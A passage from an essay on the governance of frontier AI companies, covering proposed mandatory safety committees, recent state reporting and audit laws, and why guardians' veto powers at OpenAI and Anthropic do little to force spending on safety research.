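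Legal scholars Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen propose a mandatory safety committee on the board in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). A legal requirement would be harder to trade away before a funding round than a voluntary safeguard. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without guardians will rush to take whatever business a guarded company gives up. If every frontier lab had to have a safety committee, a company with a cautious committee would be at less of a disadvantage.

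If the company's board could choose and dismiss the committee's members, it could fill the committee with people who never objected. OpenAI's rule that the chair can't sit on the company's board helps a little. Fixed terms would help more. So would a separate budget for outside testing, because the committee wouldn't have to rely on the managers it was checking.

### What the new state laws require

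New state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to write down their safety plans and report what goes wrong. California has required companies to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will also require companies to publish frameworks, and they will have 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

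None of these rules requires a lab to move a share of its money, staff or computing power to safety. Compliance will take some resources, and some of that work will be useful. But a lab could publish a modest framework, follow it exactly and pass its audit while its safety team shrank relative to the rest of the company.

The laws might affect spending indirectly. If a lab promised in its framework to spend 10% of its computing power on safety research, an auditor could check the figure, and a whistleblower could reveal if it was false. But a lab that can be penalized for breaking its promise has a good reason to leave the number out. OpenAI's policy for legal compliance already leaves out one of the company's older promises.

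### Why a power to block doesn't make anyone spend

Guardians have used some of their powers, but the record is thin.

| Power | Who can remove the holder | Who can sue | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive | Fellow directors | Fellow directors and attorneys general | Dismissed Altman in 2023 and gave in five days later |
| The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Nobody outside its own board, short of legal action | Fellow directors and attorneys general | Appointments |
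| OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model's release | Presumably the Foundation's board | Attorneys general | Two formal requests for a delay |
| Attorneys general can enforce the 2025 conditions | Voters | They bring the case themselves | Kept the nonprofit in control during the restructuring |
| Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors | Fellow trustees, or a large majority of stockholders | The company and some long-term stockholders | Appointments, with one seat empty for months |
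| Anthropic's founders cast 50.1% of the general vote | Nobody, while at least three remain | Stockholders | In force only since November 2026 |

The attorneys general achieved the clearest result, and they didn't depend on OpenAI for jobs, money or computing power. The safety committee's requests for delays are more encouraging than a power that has never been used, but a delay is much easier to accept than an order to abandon a model. OpenAI's staff prevailed over people with formal power despite having none themselves.

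The power to block a release can produce some safety work. Suppose a new model would earn OpenAI $100 million a week, and the safety committee refuses to release it until the company spends $30 million on further tests. The company will probably pay, because even one week's delay would cost more. But the committee loses this leverage once it approves the release. The leverage also covers only the work this model needs, so the committee couldn't easily use it to get ten years of research on controlling much more advanced systems.

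The power to block decisions is even less useful against accumulation. If the Foundation keeps all its shares for another year, it takes no action that anyone could veto, such as releasing a model, selling an asset or changing the mission. An attorney general might argue that a charity that never spends is neglecting its purpose, but the Foundation could answer that it was waiting for better opportunities. Reasons like that made the old ban on "unreasonable" saving so hard to enforce.

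The company could spend heavily and still do little for safety. Its charter lists "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as a way of pursuing the mission, so training a larger model might count as pursuing it. A guardian who wanted more safety research would have to persuade the directors to pay for it or replace them with people who would.

To make an organization spend its resources, someone needs a required amount, a deadline and the right to enforce both. Warren Buffett had all three when he gave shares to the Gates Foundation, because he set his conditions before making the gift. The OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the company's computing power had no way to make the company provide it.
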